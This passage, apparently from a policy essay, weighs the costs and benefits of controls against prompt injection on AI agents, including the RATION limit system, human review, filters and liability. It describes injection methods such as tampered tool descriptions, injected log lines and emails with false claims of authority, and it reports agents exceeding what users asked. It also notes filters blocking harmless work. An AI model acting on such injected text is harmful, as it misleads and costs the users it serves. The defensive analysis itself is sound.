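| Each blocked task is worth $10 | $50,000 | $25,000 | −$5,000 |
| The agent meets 400 attacks | $20,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
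| 0.2% of attacks succeed | $10,000 | $5,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.2% succeed, with $500,000 of harm each | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $890,000 |

The rule beats the better model as long as the blocked work is worth less than 40% of the expected loss. OpenAI measured an attack success rate close to 0.2% for GPT-6 Astra. As models improve, rules that block a lot of work will come to cost more than they save in low-stakes jobs, but they will still be worth having where one successful attack does great damage.

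Each defence also reduces the value of the other. Once the rule is in place, $5,000 of expected loss remains, and the better model saves $2,500 of that. If the company gets the better model first, adding the rule then saves another $12,500.

Instead of blocking the 5,000 tasks, the company could ask a person to approve them. At a minute each and $35 an hour, this would cost about $2,900. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they would prevent $6,100 of harm, for a net saving of $3,200. Reviewers would have to catch about 84% to do as well as blocking.

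### Harms that a rule can name

Controls work best when ordinary software can recognise the harmful action, such as a payment above $200 or an email to a stranger. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested a system that enforces limits on such actions and also limits the agent's total activity. They point out that an agent can do harm through a series of actions that the rules allow individually. For example, an injected line in a log could make the agent restart a service so often that nobody can use it.

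RATION, which Du and colleagues developed at the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits, such as who may receive an email or how much the agent may spend.
2. The model also matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. Records of those tasks supply a list of permitted tools and three thresholds: one for tool calls, one for calls that change data or contact outsiders, and one for the amount of text the model processes. By default, each threshold is high enough to cover 95% of past tasks.
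3. Ordinary software checks every action and blocks any that breaks an explicit limit or uses an unlisted tool.
4. If an action would exceed a threshold, the software holds it and tells the agent to reread the request. It then raises the threshold by half, so that a long but legitimate task can continue.

This budget limits activity without accounting for the risk of each action. A calendar change and a bank transfer each count as one action, and RATION never combines its counts into a single score. Du and colleagues suggest that companies add measures suited to their own field. A bank could set a threshold in dollars transferred, which would limit H more directly.

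On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, RATION cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 1.4%. Without attacks, the agent completed 63.3% of tasks with RATION and 68.3% with no defence. CaMeL and Progent stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed 0% of tasks with CaMeL and 6.7% with Progent. Du and colleagues ran these comparisons on their own system, so someone else should repeat them.

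DTap, a harder benchmark, covers 14 fields. RATION reduced the average success rate there only from 38.7% to 16.5%, with large differences between fields.

| Field | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, RATION | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 40.6% | 4.0% | 90% |
| Telecoms | 42.3% | 6.4% | 85% |
| Finance | 32.8% | 10.3% | 69% |
| Code | 69.7% | 35.3% | 49% |
| Legal | 56.7% | 34.7% | 39% |
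| Medical | 48.5% | 39.4% | 19% |

Du and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but they say RATION has less to check when tools accept free-form commands, which would fit the result for code. Customer service probably involves more standard actions, such as refunds, while the harm in legal and medical work may more often come from what the agent writes.

RATION can also help when there is no attacker. In a test where a requested web page was missing, an undefended agent behaved unsafely in 10 of 12 tasks, for example by searching parts of the site that the user hadn't mentioned, but an agent with RATION never did. Training the model to resist injections wouldn't address this behavior, because the test contained no injections.

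The case is less clear for a model that is already hardened. When Du and colleagues added RATION to a model trained with Meta SecAlign, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. With the 1,000 attacks and $5,000 of harm per successful attack in the example above, that would save $70,000. But the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 86.6% to 78.4%, which would cost $164,000 at $2 a task. The benchmark is small, so the drop could be due to chance, and a company would need to measure it on its own tasks before deciding.

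Controls are also worth more when nobody can undo the harm. If an agent deletes a backed-up file, H is only the time it takes to restore it. If the agent sends cryptocurrency to a thief, H is usually the full amount. A delay can make such a payment reversible. Suppose the rule in the example held the 5,000 tasks for a day instead of blocking them, each delay cost 20 cents, and the company discovered 80% of the frauds in time. The rule would save the same $35,000 as before, and all 5,000 tasks would still get done.

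Persistent attackers are another reason to limit H. The formula treats N as fixed, but attempts are cheap, so an attacker can respond to a lower f by making more of them. A spending cap still limits the loss when one succeeds.

### Tasks that no rule can foresee

Xiang and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to look into a bug report and propose a fix. The report's command for reproducing the bug downloads and runs a script. The script could be malicious, but programmers often reproduce bugs this way. If a ban on downloaded scripts blocked 20% of the million tasks in the example, the lost work would be worth $400,000, far more than the $50,000 that attacks cost. The company would do better with a model that is good at recognising suspicious scripts, preferably running in a sandbox.

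Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no fixed rule can stop every attack without blocking some legitimate requests. In one of their examples, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the approval is real and refuse if it isn't, but the email reads the same either way. A fixed rule for such claims would therefore either block honest requests or reward people who lie.

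Their argument is informal, and it doesn't show how often a rule will go wrong. It also assumes that the agent can't check the claim before deciding. Suppose 90% of such claims are true, wrongly refusing an honest one costs $5, and the refund is $200. Refusing every request then costs an average of $4.50 per request, and paying every request costs an average of $20. Asking the head of department might take only $1 of their time. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian likewise call for better ways to verify what an agent reads.

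Hardening doesn't automatically give a model the judgement that these cases require. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. In one email of each pair, the sender claimed that the reader's assistant already had authority to act, and the other email made no such claim. When the user had asked only for a summary, the agent should not have replied to either. An ordinary Llama model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, while the same model hardened with SecAlign replied to 88.2%. Perhaps the hardening had taught it to resist obvious injected commands, which these emails didn't contain.

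The developer could have used a simple control that would have worked better here, which was to withhold the email tool, because writing a summary never requires sending an email. The model's judgement matters more when the user has given broad permission, for instance by asking the agent to do whatever the emails require. An attacker then has more room to invent a convincing context. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tailored false context to an email assistant, their attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for fixed attacks.

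### When the harm is in the text

In one test by Du and colleagues, a user asked for the amount owed on an internet bill. The attacker had altered the billing tool's description to include an instruction to round up to the next $10. The agent looked up the right customer, received a figure of $75.89 and told the user $80.00. Every action it took was legitimate, so RATION had nothing to block. Restoring the tool's original description largely eliminated attacks of this kind, but a false billing rule could also arrive in a document the agent has to read.

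Software can check some answers. Xiang and colleagues propose that a language model write a small checking program for each step. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program could accept only a number from the right cell of the revenue table. A similar program could reject the $80.00, because the billing system never returned that figure. But a program that detects a biased product recommendation, or a summary that leaves out the main objection, would be much harder to write. For such tasks the best defence is a model that is hard to manipulate.

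Text can also be harmful because the user wants it to be, as when someone asks for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. This is misuse rather than deception, but the developer may again have no later action to block. The developer can train the model to refuse, filter the exchange or restrict who may use the model.

Anthropic applies different filters to different users of the same model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

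According to SC Media, the cybersecurity filter had two stages when Anthropic launched the first version, Fable 5, in June 2026. The first stage screened the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a separate classifier made the final decision on anything the first flagged. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards affected under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests.

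These false alarms make the model less useful. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), the next version, Fable 5.1, scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a coding benchmark. The cybersecurity filters caused the gap, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The same post reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the weaker fallback model. Handing a question to another model may therefore prevent misuse but leave the system easier to attack.

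Filters can still be worthwhile because H is so large. Suppose they wrongly flag 3% of a million sessions, and each wrong flag costs $1. The $30,000 is worth paying if the filters remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of contributing to a $3 billion disaster. Filters are harder to justify for a vaccine laboratory, whose researchers might trigger the biology filter in half of their sessions and are much less likely to be planning an attack.

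Restricted access suits such users. It lowers N, because most would-be attackers never reach the less restricted version. But a thief who stole a researcher's login would still reach it, so the laboratory should protect those accounts with security keys.

### How far to trust the model

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants companies to rely on the model's good behaviour as little as possible. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he compares a capable model to a powerful insider, who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's control without being malicious. Companies already know how to limit insiders' privileges, log their actions and keep important systems separate.

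Nadella would put the controls outside the model, where it can't tamper with them, and assume from the start that an attacker has compromised the model. An authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. No single model should be essential to an important outcome or check its own work, which would help with the weaknesses that all copies of a model share. He also insists that the company using the model is still responsible, whatever assurances the developer gives.

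His strongest point is that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings, which means that f is uncertain. Suppose a model's tests show a success rate of 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that it has an undiscovered weakness that lets through 20% of attacks. The average success rate is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%,

about 21 times the tested rate. In the main example, the rule would lose $5,500 a year if the tested rate were right, but on average it gains about $84,000.

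However, Nadella doesn't estimate how much work his controls would prevent, and by the calculations above some controls cost more than they save. An emergency brake also only works if somebody notices the problem in time, whereas a cap on transfers works even if nobody is watching.

OpenAI is more hopeful that models will come to resist deception better than people do. It still advises developers to ask what controls a human would need in the same job and then build them, which is close to Nadella's advice. They disagree mostly about how long those controls will be worth their cost. If OpenAI is right about future models, companies could relax the controls on drafting emails much sooner than those on sending large payments.

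Xiang and colleagues would design the model and the system together. Restricting what a checking model sees, as they propose, also lets developers train it for only one narrow task, which should be easier than making it resist any text in any task. Training an agent to ignore an injected instruction doesn't settle whether it should go on using the rest of the document once it has spotted the injection. Xiang and colleagues think it often shouldn't, and a separate control could discard the document or ask the user.

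### Who pays when an agent is deceived

A company applying the decision rule has a reason to count only its own losses. The developer has the most influence over f, and the deployer (the company that puts the agent to work) has the most influence over H because it chooses the agent's tools and permissions. Users often control little beyond what they ask for.

Suppose the developer could halve the attack success rate in the main example for $10,000. This would prevent $25,000 in losses, but a developer that bears less than 40% of the losses would be better off doing nothing. Incentives can also make a company too cautious. A bank that pays for all fraud but loses nothing when it blocks a legitimate payment would welcome a rule that prevents $45,000 of fraud, even if the rule cost its customers $100,000.

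*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts, but it is a consultant's blog post, and the banks' actual terms may contain exceptions. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that banks may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the customer authorised. This makes it hard for them to tell a deceived agent from a customer who regrets a purchase.

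In September, a group of banks warned that consumer protection has not caught up with shopping agents, according to *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026). In December, RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* raised the same concern about fraudsters who deceive the agent instead of the customer.

A business that deploys an agent will probably have to honour what the agent does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a court is likely to treat the agent as the deployer's instrument, so an order the agent places within its scope binds the deployer. Good controls may help in other disputes, since *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that robust best practices can sometimes shield a company from liability.

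Developers may face more pressure in Europe. EU countries have until December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software and AI. The directive makes producers liable for defects even if they weren't negligent, and lets a court presume a defect if the producer withholds technical evidence. But it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone whose only loss was money their agent sent to a fraudster.

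Britain's refund rules for payment scams, which split the cost between the sending and receiving banks, are a possible template. A similar split between developers and deployers would give both a reason to improve the part they control. It would work better if agents had to attach the customer's limits to each payment, such as a maximum of $200 and a named shop. The bank could then reject any payment outside those limits, and a customer who had set none would have a weaker claim to a refund.
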